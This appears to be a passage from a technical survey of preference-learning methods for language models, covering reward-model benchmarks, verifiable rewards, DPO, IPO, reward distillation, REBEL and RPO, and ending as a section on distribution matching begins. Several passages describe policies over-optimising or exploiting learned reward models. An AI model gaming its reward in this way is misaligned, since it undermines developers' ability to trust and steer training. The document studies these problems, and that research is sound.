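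To test whether the benchmark predicts anything useful, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses on seven other tests. Benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the chosen responses.

The benchmark predicted PPO results much less well. The researchers trained policies with 17 reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on standard tests. Poor reward models gave poor policies, but all the decent ones raised that average to about 60, even though their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse. They had started from a different language model than the policy, or had learned from prompts unlike those used in PPO. A developer who picks the top reward model from a leaderboard may therefore get a worse policy than one who trains a moderately good reward model from the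 same starting point as the policy. Malik and colleagues recommend copying the recipe of a good reward model instead of downloading the model itself.

The weaker link with PPO fits the evidence on over-optimisation, since PPO can move a policy much further than best-of-16 does.

### Programs that check answers

On some tasks a program can replace the reward model. It compares a final answer with the known correct one, or runs code against a set of tests, and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Researchers call training on these scores "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". Gunjal and colleagues treat it as training on a rubric with a single item.

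With these rewards, the optimal policy $\pi^*$ multiplies the reference policy's probability of each correct response by $e^{1/\beta}$ and then normalises. If the reference policy solves a problem 20% of the time, the optimal policy at $\beta=0.5$ solves it 65% of the time. The correct responses keep their relative probabilities because the program gives them all the same reward. An ordinary reward model nearly always scores some correct responses above others, whether or not people prefer them.

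A program that checks only the final answer can accept a solution that got there by bad reasoning, which is one reason Lightman and colleagues' step labels beat final-answer checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes checklists that penalise such reasoning. It also reports that combining programmatic rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open ones outperformed either alone.

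Developers of released models have combined the methods in much the same way. Alibaba's report on Qwen3 (2025) describes three kinds of reward for general training: fixed rules, a language model that compares the response with a reference answer, and, for requests without a reference answer, a reward model trained on human preferences. Moonshot AI's report on Kimi K2 (2025) describes using programmatic checks where possible. For open-ended requests, the model ranks its own responses by a rubric, and training uses results from checkable tasks to keep improving its judgement.

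DeepSeek's report on R1 (2025), a model trained to reason at length, explains why its developers avoided learned rewards for mathematics and code. They used rules that check the answer and its format instead of outcome or process reward models, because a policy may exploit a learned reward in a long training run and because retraining the reward model takes extra computing and complicates the process. For general helpfulness and safety, where no program could decide which response was better, they still used reward models trained on preferences.

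## Direct Preference Optimization: the reward model folded into the policy

Even with a better reward model, developers still have to run a reinforcement learning stage, which is slow, unstable and needs up to four networks. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, removes both that stage and the separate reward model. It trains the policy directly on the comparisons, with a loss of the same form as the reward model's.

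### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from the optimal policy for the RLHF objective:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This formula gives the policy that goes with a reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward that goes with a policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The awkward term is still $Z(x)$, the sum over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model only uses the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels:

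$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

The last step is to put a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$. Each response then has an implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta=\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is the score that the policy itself defines. Using these scores in the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

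$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Everything in this loss is easy to compute, because a language model can give the probability of any complete response. Training needs no sampling.

The earlier example with three answers shows this cancellation. At $\beta=1$, the optimal policy changed the probabilities of A, B and C from (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) to about (0.19, 0.35, 0.46). The implicit rewards are therefore 0.654, 0.143 and −0.262. Each is lower than the original score (0.916, 0.405 and 0) by $\beta\log Z = 0.262$. The gaps between answers are unchanged, so the policy still encodes the 71.4% probability that people choose A over C.

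The equivalence with RLHF assumes that the policy class can represent every distribution over responses. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward function, up to a constant for each prompt, has the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for some model $\pi$. If the network being trained can't express that model, the two methods can settle on different policies even with unlimited data. Reinforcement learning looks for the available policy closest to $\pi^*$ in reverse KL, measured on the policy's own responses, whereas DPO looks for the one whose implicit rewards best predict the recorded choices between responses in the dataset.

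### What an update does

The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

A step against this gradient raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's, and the factor in front scales the size of the step. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so every implicit reward is zero and the factor is 0.5. The factor rises to 0.88 if the loser's implicit reward is 2 points above the winner's, and falls to 0.12 if it is 2 points below. Pairs that the policy ranks wrongly therefore get most of the correction. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model's text degenerated.

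The DPO experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 rated DPO's output above the human-written summary about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. People comparing DPO and PPO directly chose DPO's summary 58% of the time. On Anthropic's dialogue data, DPO did about as well as using a reward model to pick the best of 128 responses. The researchers had no working PPO policy to compare with on dialogue, since the public one they tried did no better than the base model.

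They also noticed a slight fall in DPO's performance late in training and asked whether it was a form of over-optimisation.

### One comparison, seen once

Most preference datasets contain a single label for each pair. Suppose one labeller compared two responses, once, and picked the first. Let $h$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the winner over the loser, relative to the reference policy:

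$$h=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

The loss for this pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$, which falls as $h$ grows and never reaches zero.

| Gap in implicit reward, βh | Loss | Change in odds at β = 1 | Change in odds at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | none | none |
| 1 | 0.31 | × 2.7 | × 22,000 |
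| 3 | 0.05 | × 20 | × 10¹³ |
| 5 | 0.007 | × 148 | × 5 × 10²¹ |

With a larger $\beta$, the policy moves less for a given reduction in the loss. But at any $\beta$ a larger gap gives a lower loss, so the minimum lies at an infinite gap, where the loser has zero probability.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) traces this to the Bradley-Terry model. Under that model, a preference of 100% requires an infinite difference in reward, which no finite KL penalty can offset. Small samples often show unanimous preferences, even though real preferences are rarely unanimous. If 80% of people prefer one response, three labellers will all choose it 51% of the time, and the data will then show a preference of 100%.

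An explicit reward model has the same loss and so, in principle, the same problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF avoids it in practice because regularisation and limited training make the reward model underfit, which keeps its scores finite. Once those scores are fixed, $\beta$ controls how far the optimal policy moves from the reference policy. If the reward model puts the winner 5 points ahead, the optimal policy multiplies the winner's odds against the loser by $5\times10^{21}$ when $\beta$ is 0.1, but by only 148 when $\beta$ is 1, however long reinforcement learning runs. With DPO, the gap keeps growing as training continues. Stopping early limits the damage there too, but then how far the policy moves depends largely on the stopping time instead of $\beta$.

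### Where the probability goes

The loss depends only on the ratio between the winner's and the loser's probabilities, so it places no value on the winner being likely. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, equally likely under the reference policy, and the data contain one comparison, which the first answer won against the second. Here are two policies with exactly the same DPO loss:

| Policy | Winner | Loser | Answer not in the data |
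|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 0.9 | 0.00009 | 0.09991 |
| Degenerate | 0.001 | 0.0000001 | 0.9989999 |

In both, the winner is 10,000 times as likely as the loser. The second policy almost never gives the answer that the labeller liked.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats et al., 2024) proves a general version of this. The proof assumes that no response appears in more than one pair in the dataset and that the policy has a separate parameter for every response. Under those conditions, a policy reaches the global minimum of the DPO loss if and only if the total probability of all the losers goes to zero while every winner keeps some probability above zero. The minima therefore include policies that put nearly all their probability on responses absent from the data, and $\beta$ only affects how fast training approaches them.

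Disjoint pairs describe most preference data fairly well. A separate parameter for each response is less realistic, because a language model shares its parameters across all responses, so what it learns from one pair affects the others. The theorem shows that the loss allows these policies, but not that training a language model leads to them.

Fisch and colleagues therefore also follow the training steps in a very crude model with shared parameters, where a text's probability depends only on how often each word occurs. They show that DPO eventually moves probability from the winner to texts consisting only of the word that most distinguishes the winner from the loser. If "the cat sat" beats "the dog sat", that text is "cat cat cat". With a vocabulary of these four words, the winner's probability starts at 1.6%, rises to 2.2% and then falls towards zero as the probability of "cat cat cat"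 approaches 100%. The problem is worse when the two responses are similar, because the whole update then applies to the few words that differ. Stopping early is an awkward remedy, since pairs that differ more may still need training when similar pairs have already started to go wrong.

Researchers have often seen the probabilities of both winning and losing responses fall when they train real language models with DPO. This doesn't by itself mean that training has failed. Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the winning responses first, which makes those responses roughly a sample from the reference. Their average log-ratio is then about $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which becomes negative as soon as the policy moves away from the reference. The fall is a problem if the lost probability doesn't move to better responses, and the DPO loss doesn't measure where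 it goes.

### IPO's finite margin

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed to change the objective so that its solution is finite. They first write RLHF as a special case of a broader problem:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y\succ y')\big)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\mu$ is the policy that produced the responses in the dataset, and $\Psi$ is any function that never decreases. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO correspond to $\Psi(q)=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, which goes to infinity as $q$ approaches 1. With this function, raising a win rate from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the reward, while raising it from 50% to 60% adds 0.4. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) uses $\Psi(q)=q$ instead, so the same improvements add 0.009 and 0.1. The reward can never exceed 1, so the KL penalty still limits how far the policy moves from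 the reference policy, even when every label agrees.

As with DPO, some algebra turns the objective into a loss on recorded comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big]$$

A single comparison now gives the policy a target for $h$. At $\beta=0.1$ the target is 5, which multiplies the winner's odds by 148. At $\beta=1$ it is 0.5, which multiplies them by 1.65. The loss penalizes going past the target as much as falling short by the same amount. If people disagree about a pair, the conflicting labels pull $h$ in opposite directions, so an 80–20 split gives a target 60% as large as a unanimous one.

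This solves the infinite-gap problem, but $h$ is still a ratio. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that the IPO loss keeps the winner-to-loser ratio near the reference policy's without keeping the probability of either response near its reference value. The policy can meet the target exactly while both responses become very unlikely. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the best policy is unique, but their proof requires comparisons that cover every response the reference policy can produce, and no real dataset comes close to that coverage.

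A fixed margin can also be too small. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that if the reference policy favours the loser by more than the margin, a policy with zero IPO loss still favours the loser. At $\beta=0.1$, this happens when the loser is more than 148 times as likely as the winner under the reference policy. That ratio is small for text, since eight extra tokens with a probability of 50% each make a response 256 times less likely.

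### Over-optimisation without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and Finn, two of the researchers behind DPO, returned to the question about its late decline. The researchers trained models of 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, a method whose loss drops to zero once the gap in implicit reward reaches 1. They tried seven values of $\beta$ for each method and size, 63 combinations in all, and saved each model at four points during its single pass through the data. For 256 new posts, GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

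For all three methods, the win rate rose with distance from the reference policy and then fell. With a weak penalty, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs reached their highest win rate after only a quarter of the data, and further training lowered it while their KL kept growing. The smallest models began to decline almost at once. IPO stayed closer to the reference at the same $\beta$ and its win rate fell less, with little or no decline at the largest size, which supports the case for a finite margin. A win rate from 256 posts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the exact location of each peak is uncertain, but the same rise and fall appeared across methods and sizes, and also for DPO and SLiC with a different model on Anthropic's dialogue data.

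Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits these win rates, but a simple quadratic in $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ fits about equally well. The similarity of the curves is therefore better evidence that they share a general pattern than that they follow the same law.

This result occurs even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit and generates no responses during training. When a separate reward model overrates an unfamiliar response, the error does no harm until a policy produces that response. In DPO, the implicit reward of every response directly determines its probability, so an error about responses outside the data already changes what the model writes.

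The comparisons allow many such mistakes. Suppose one labeller prefers the first of three equally likely answers to the second, and another labeller prefers the second to the first. These labels fix the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, so the gap no longer grows without limit. But a policy that gives each of them half the probability has the same loss as one that gives almost all of it to the third answer, which nobody judged, and splits the rest equally between the first two.

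The researchers also built a case small enough to track every possible output. They trained a small network to make a series of three-way choices, first on three demonstrations and then on a single comparison. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data at each of three values of $\beta$. The DPO runs were noisy, and one comparison is extremely little data, but the test shows that IPO's margin does not protect against this kind of drift.

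Training statistics were little help in predicting the decline. Among models of the same size, those whose implicit rewards ranked held-out comparisons more accurately did not write better summaries, and a lower loss did not indicate a better policy. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL but did not remove the decline, so longer answers can't have been the only cause. Developers who use DPO therefore still need some outside judgement of quality to decide when to stop training, even though they no longer train a reward model.

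One remedy is to add a term that depends on more than the two responses in a pair. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called value-incentivized preference optimization. For fixed datasets, it adds a penalty proportional to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{cal}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ to the DPO loss, where $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ is a policy that the developer chooses. This forward KL becomes very large when the trained policy gives almost no probability to responses that $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ would give. If $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ is the reference policy in the three-answer table above, the divergence is 2.8 for the useful policy and 6.6 for the degenerate one, which breaks the tie between them. But the penalty also makes it harder to train away bad responses that $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ gives often.

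### Variants and current use

Many later methods change one part of DPO. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs only single responses marked good or bad, rather than pairs. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) explains that KTO's loss comes from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses. Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) drops the reference policy and uses the average log-probability per token as the implicit reward, so that a response doesn't gain or lose from its length alone. It also requires the preferred response to lead by a set margin. Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) merges preference training with the fine-tuning stage before it. Its loss is the ordinary loss for imitating the preferred response plus a term that contrasts the odds of the two responses. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, compare all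 three methods and note that ORPO also works without a reference policy.

Fisch and colleagues wrote that DPO had become the preferred method in smaller academic projects and in some large ones, naming Llama 3 and OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 covers research more than products. Raheja and Pochhi still include DPO among the methods that practitioners have to choose between. They also describe an iterative form in which the current policy writes new responses, a judge compares them and DPO trains the policy on the results. Chen and colleagues present value-incentivized preference optimization in a similar loop, reversing the sign of the extra term to encourage exploration. In safety research, *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses a variant of IPO, partly because bounded preferences can't overwhelm the KL penalty.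 By contrast, the 2025 reports on Qwen3, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek's R1 all describe reinforcement learning on explicit rewards.

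## Reward distillation: keeping the reward model and dropping reinforcement learning

DPO dropped both reinforcement learning and the separate reward model, and reward distillation brings back only the reward model. Developers train the reward model on the comparisons as usual and use it to score pairs of responses. They then train the policy by ordinary regression, so that the difference between its implicit rewards for two responses matches the difference between their scores.

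"Distillation" usually means training a small language model to imitate a large one. In reward distillation, the policy learns from a reward model's scores instead of another model's text, and the policy can be larger or smaller than the reward model.

### A target for every pair

Fisch and colleagues, who showed that DPO's loss allows degenerate policies, proposed a squared loss as part of the remedy:

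$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_1,y_2)}\Big[\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-\beta h\big)^2\Big]$$

As in the account of DPO, $h$ is the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of $y_1$ over $y_2$ relative to the reference policy, so $\beta h$ is the gap in implicit reward.

Suppose a labeller preferred the first response in a pair, and a reward model trained on the whole dataset scores it 1.5 points higher.

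| Gap in implicit reward, βh | DPO loss | Distillation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 12.25 |

The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens, whereas the squared loss has slope $2(\beta h-1.5)$ and starts rising once $\beta h$ passes 1.5. This optimum is finite but can still be extreme. It multiplies the winner's odds by 4.5 at $\beta=1$ and by 3.3 million at $\beta=0.1$.

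As in RLHF, this relies on regularisation or early stopping to keep the reward model's own gaps reasonable.

IPO has a finite optimum too, but its target is a gap of half a point for every pair, even when one response is only slightly better. Consistent labels can therefore produce conflicting targets. If labellers prefer A to B and B to C, IPO puts A one point above C. If another labeller then prefers A to C, the target for that gap is half a point, and the best compromise is two thirds of a point. Fisch and colleagues point out that the extra comparison should have increased confidence in A. The gaps from a reward model can't conflict like this, because the gap between A and C is always the sum of the other two.

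Distillation takes little more compute than DPO once the reward model exists. The reward model scores each pair of responses once, before policy training starts, and scoring is much faster than generating text. The pairs need no human labels, so developers can score as many as they like.

### What the data must cover

Fisch and colleagues prove that a policy that minimises the distillation loss also maximises the RLHF objective, if the reference policy can produce every response and the data can include every pair of responses. For the RLHF optimum $\pi^*$, $\beta h$ equals the score gap, so the loss is zero on every pair. Any other policy with zero loss must have the same probability ratio as $\pi^*$ between every two responses. Since both sets of probabilities add up to one, the policies are identical. The proof doesn't use the Bradley-Terry model, and the scores can come from any source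 as long as they are finite.

The coverage condition matters because the distillation loss constrains only the responses in the data. In the running example, the reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and their scores are 0.92, 0.41 and 0. If the data contain only the pair A and B, the loss at $\beta=1$ sets the ratio of their probabilities at 5 to 9 but leaves C's probability unconstrained. The RLHF optimum (0.19, 0.35, 0.46) has zero loss, but so does (0.001, 0.0018, 0.997). Distillation therefore avoids DPO's infinite gaps, but probability can still move to responses outside the data.

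Scoring the pair B and C as well would determine all three probabilities without another human label. No dataset can cover every possible response, but developers can easily improve coverage by generating and scoring more pairs. Fisch and colleagues didn't do this in their main experiments, where they trained the policy on the same pairs as the reward model.

### REBEL: the same regression on fresh samples

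Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, apply the squared loss to responses from the policy itself. Their algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Draw two responses to each prompt. At least one comes from the current policy $\pi_t$, and the other can come from $\pi_t$ or a fixed dataset.
2. Score both with the reward model.
3. Fit the next policy with the squared loss, using $\pi_t$ in place of the reference policy and $1/\eta$ in place of $\beta$.

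If the regression is perfect, each round gives $\pi_{t+1}\propto\pi_t\,e^{\eta r}$. With $\eta=1$, one round takes the three-answer policy to (0.19, 0.35, 0.46), which is the RLHF optimum at $\beta=1$. Ten rounds take it to the optimum at $\beta=0.1$, where A has 98% of the probability. The policy therefore keeps changing with each round unless the reward includes a penalty for diverging from the original model.

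There is a close connection with policy gradients. If both responses to a prompt come from the current policy, a gradient step on half the distillation loss changes the parameters in the direction

$$\beta\,\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)-\beta h\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_1)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_2)\big)$$

The first bracket is the KL-penalized reward of $y_1$ minus that of $y_2$. This is a REINFORCE update that uses the other response's KL-penalized reward as the baseline. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves the result for any number of responses per prompt.

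Gao, Chang and colleagues also show that solving the regression perfectly in each round amounts to mirror descent, a classical optimisation method. A single approximate step gives the natural policy gradient, which limits how far the policy's distribution moves, rather than its parameters. That method requires a matrix that is impractical to compute for large models, and PPO's clipping is a rough substitute. REBEL does without the matrix, the clipping and PPO's value function. It is still reinforcement learning, because the policy generates responses throughout training and learns from their rewards.

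Their main guarantee is more realistic than one that requires a perfect fit everywhere. If the average squared error of each regression is at most $\epsilon$, then after $T$ rounds the best policy so far falls short of any comparison policy by at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac1T}+\sqrt{C\epsilon}$$

Here $C$ is the largest ratio between the comparison policy's probability for a response and the probability of drawing that response as the second member of a pair. If the comparison policy gives some response 100 times as often as it is drawn, the second term can be ten times $\sqrt\epsilon$. So the guarantee also depends on coverage, but only of the responses that a good policy would give.

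The experiments used models that are now small and old. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 compared each method's output with human-written summaries for 600 posts:

| Model size | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 42.7% | 47.2% | 51.7% | 55.1% |
| 2.8 billion | 53.7% | 63.1% | 67.4% | 70.2% |
| 6.9 billion | 68.4% | not tested | 77.6% | 78.1% |

Iterative DPO also samples new responses and uses the reward model to choose a winner, but it doesn't use the size of the score gap. REBEL beat it by seven or eight points, which is good evidence that the size is useful. REBEL's advantage over PPO is smaller, and the PPO result for the largest model comes from another team's experiments.

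The results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 were less clear. DPO and the first round of REBEL trained on the same machine-scored pairs. In comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo's answers, REBEL won 41.8% of the time and DPO 41.6%. Correcting for length raised these figures to 48.3% and 44.9%. Two further rounds raised REBEL's corrected figure slightly but lowered its score on a harder set of prompts from 34.5 to 30.0. Gao, Chang and colleagues suspect overfitting.

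### Reward-aware preference optimisation

NVIDIA used a related method to train Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct, released in 2024. Its developers began with DPO, and as usual the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses fell. Longer training improved some test results but worsened others. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) explains that some rejected responses were only slightly worse than the preferred ones, yet DPO trained the model away from them as if they were bad.

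Most of the preference data was synthetic, and a reward model trained on 10,000 human-annotated examples had ranked many of the responses. The score gaps were therefore already available. Reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO) trains the policy to match them, but it measures the mismatch with a KL divergence between two win probabilities instead of a squared difference:

$$D(a\,\|\,b)=\sigma(b)\log\frac{\sigma(b)}{\sigma(a)}+\big(1-\sigma(b)\big)\log\frac{1-\sigma(b)}{1-\sigma(a)}$$

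Here $a=\beta h$ is the policy's gap and $b$ is the reward model's gap multiplied by a constant. Both distances are zero when the gaps match, but they treat errors differently. If the reward model's gap is 8 and the policy's is 5, the squared error is 9, although both gaps imply that the winner is almost certain to be preferred. The KL distance is only 0.005. If the reward model's gap is 0 and the policy's is 3, the squared error is again 9, but the KL distance is 0.86, because the policy's gap implies a 95% chance that the winner is preferred and the reward model's implies 50%. RPO matches probabilities instead of raw scores, as preference distillation would a year later.

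The developers ran DPO on 160,000 examples, then three rounds of RPO on 300,000. Each round used the previous round's policy as its starting point and reference. They kept a small extra loss that trained the policy to imitate the preferred responses. They reported that one round improved the model on every task and that further rounds continued to help. Since RPO came after DPO and used more data, these results don't isolate the effect of changing the loss.

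Sun and colleagues, also at NVIDIA, later showed that several methods fit the same pattern. Each brings $\beta h$ closer to a target, and they differ in the target and the way they measure distance:

| Method | Distance | Target for βh |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | KL between win probabilities | infinity |
| IPO | squared difference | ½ for every pair |
| Fisch and colleagues' distillation | squared difference | the reward model's gap |
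| RPO in Nemotron-4 | KL between win probabilities | the reward model's gap |

They compared the methods in a simulation, with the Nemotron reward model as the true judge. The policies were Llama 3 models fine-tuned on responses written by Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct, which is distillation in the more common sense. For each new prompt, the researchers sampled several responses and paired the one the judge scored highest with another chosen at random. After training on these fixed pairs, the policies beat their starting models at the following rates:

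| Method | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, win-loss labels only | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| RPO, KL distance | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| RPO, squared difference | 63.3% | 72.1% |

So even perfectly accurate scores gave no advantage over plain labels here. The squared loss did clearly worse than DPO, possibly because it puts a lot of weight on the exact size of large gaps, where a few points make little difference to the predicted preference. The labels were also unusually clean, since the judge never contradicted itself. Score gaps might be more useful with human labels, where a single choice is often weak evidence of how strong the preference is. The 70-billion-parameter results come from single runs.

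### Several candidates at once

Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *DDO-RM*, extend the idea to a set of candidate responses. Their method calculates the current policy's probability $p_i$ for each candidate, normalised so that the set adds up to one, and gets a score $r_i$ from the reward model. It then forms a target distribution

$$q_i=\frac{p_i\,e^{\eta r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{\eta r_j/\tau}}$$

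where $\eta$ is a step size and $\tau$ a temperature, and trains the policy to match it with a cross-entropy loss. For the three running answers, with $\eta/\tau=1$, the first target is again (0.19, 0.35, 0.46). The formula is the RLHF solution applied to a short list, where the awkward sum $Z$ is easy to compute.

DDO-RM recalculates its target from the current policy at every step. The policy matches this target only when all candidates that still have probability have the same score. With long enough training, the policy would concentrate on the highest-scoring candidate, unlike a policy trained with the fixed gaps of Fisch's loss. DDO-RM's loss also doesn't depend on the candidates' total probability, so it doesn't prevent probability from moving to responses outside the list.

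The only test of DDO-RM is small. Zhang and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter model with two candidates per prompt, which leaves the method's main advantage untested. The trained policy ranked 56.0% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 52.4% for DPO and 50% by chance, but its generated text wasn't tested. DDO-RM also used a reward model, which DPO didn't, and the researchers say PPO with the same reward model would be a fairer comparison.

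### When the reward model is wrong

Distillation aims at the RLHF optimum, so the policy inherits the reward model's errors just as it would under reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues warn that their method is more sensitive to poorly calibrated reward scores than a method that uses only the order of two responses, because it uses the scores to shape a whole distribution.

Sun and colleagues trained policies with RPO on fresh samples, using the KL distance and scores from either the true judge or a reward model that had learned from the judge's choices. With the judge's own scores, the 70-billion-parameter policy beat its starting model 85.7% of the time. With the learned reward model, it won only 52.9% of the time, far less often than DPO trained on fixed pairs. The learned model's scores kept rising while the judge's fell. The researchers had made no special effort to train a good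 reward model, so the result shows how much harm a carelessly chosen one can do. Fixed pairs may be safer because the reward model then scores only responses similar to those it learned from.

Fisch and colleagues respond to this problem with a family of reward models $r_1,\dots,r_k$, at least one of which should be reasonably accurate. Their pessimistic objective looks for a policy that improves on the reference even according to the least favourable member:

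$$\max_\pi\,\min_i\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_i]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r_i]\Big\}-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

A family of reward models that is too small may not contain an accurate one. If the family is too large, almost any change to the policy will score poorly under some member, and the policy will stay close to the reference.

They then argue that the solution is the optimal policy for one member of the family, namely the policy with the smallest forward KL from the reference. Their proof swaps the maximum and the minimum, which is valid if the family includes every weighted average of its members but can fail for a short list. Suppose the reference gives two answers with equal probability, and two reward models rank them in opposite ways. The pessimistic objective then leaves the policy at the reference, while the theorem selects a policy that favours one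 answer. For a small family, the training loss based on this result is therefore better regarded as a heuristic:

$$\min_i\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(r_i,\pi_\theta)+\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

In each batch, the policy learns from whichever reward model it already matches best. The KL term keeps the policy near the reference policy, much like the forward-KL penalty in value-incentivized preference optimization. Developers can also use the KL term with a single reward model, or add it to DPO without a reward model.

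To test these ideas, Fisch and colleagues skewed a set of Reddit summary comparisons by length. They relabelled every pair with an "oracle" reward model, so they knew the true reward. The oracle scored the longer summary higher in 61% of the pairs that differed enough in length. They then selected seven training sets of 30,000 pairs each, with the share of pairs in which the longer summary won ranging from 20% to 80%. They trained each method on each set and used the oracle to score the new summaries.

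When the longer summary won half the time or less, all the distillation methods beat both DPO and IPO at the 1% significance level. These cases are harder because the data favour short summaries more than the oracle does. Distilling from the family of reward models generally worked best there. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, plain distillation from one reward model did best and again significantly outperformed DPO and IPO. DPO with the added KL term did no better than distillation, which suggests that the reward model contributed more than the KL term did.

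The family of reward models worked because the researchers knew that length was the problem and trained its five members on subsets with different length biases. Policies trained on data that favoured short summaries mostly matched the members that favoured long ones. When the researchers instead built a family from different stages of one reward model's training, they saw no improvement. The oracle was also a reward model, apparently built from the same small language model as the others, so its choices may have been easier to learn than people's.

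The differences were small on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, which the researchers had not skewed. A language model judged the family-trained policy better than the starting model 65.8% of the time, compared with 65.6% for plain distillation and 64.2% for DPO. In direct comparisons with DPO, the family-trained policy won 49.7% and lost 46.9%, while plain distillation won 48.2% and lost the same share.

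## Matching a distribution instead of maximising a score: proposals since 2020

Reward distillation changes how a policy learns, but it still aims at the RLHF optimum $\pi^*$. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, treat the aim itself as a choice. In their account a developer makes two separate decisions: which target distribution the policy should learn, and which divergence to minimise on the way there. RLHF pairs the target $\pi^*$ with reverse KL, but other pairings are possible. They consider three kinds of target, each of which reweights the original model's output and then normalises it:

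| What the developer wants | Target, before normalising | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Every text meets a condition | $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,b(y)$, where $b$ is 1 or 0 | No curse words |
| Texts score well | $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ | Positive sentiment |
| A given share of texts has a property | $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\lambda\phi(y)}$ | Half of all biographies are about women |

### Fixing the share of outputs with a property

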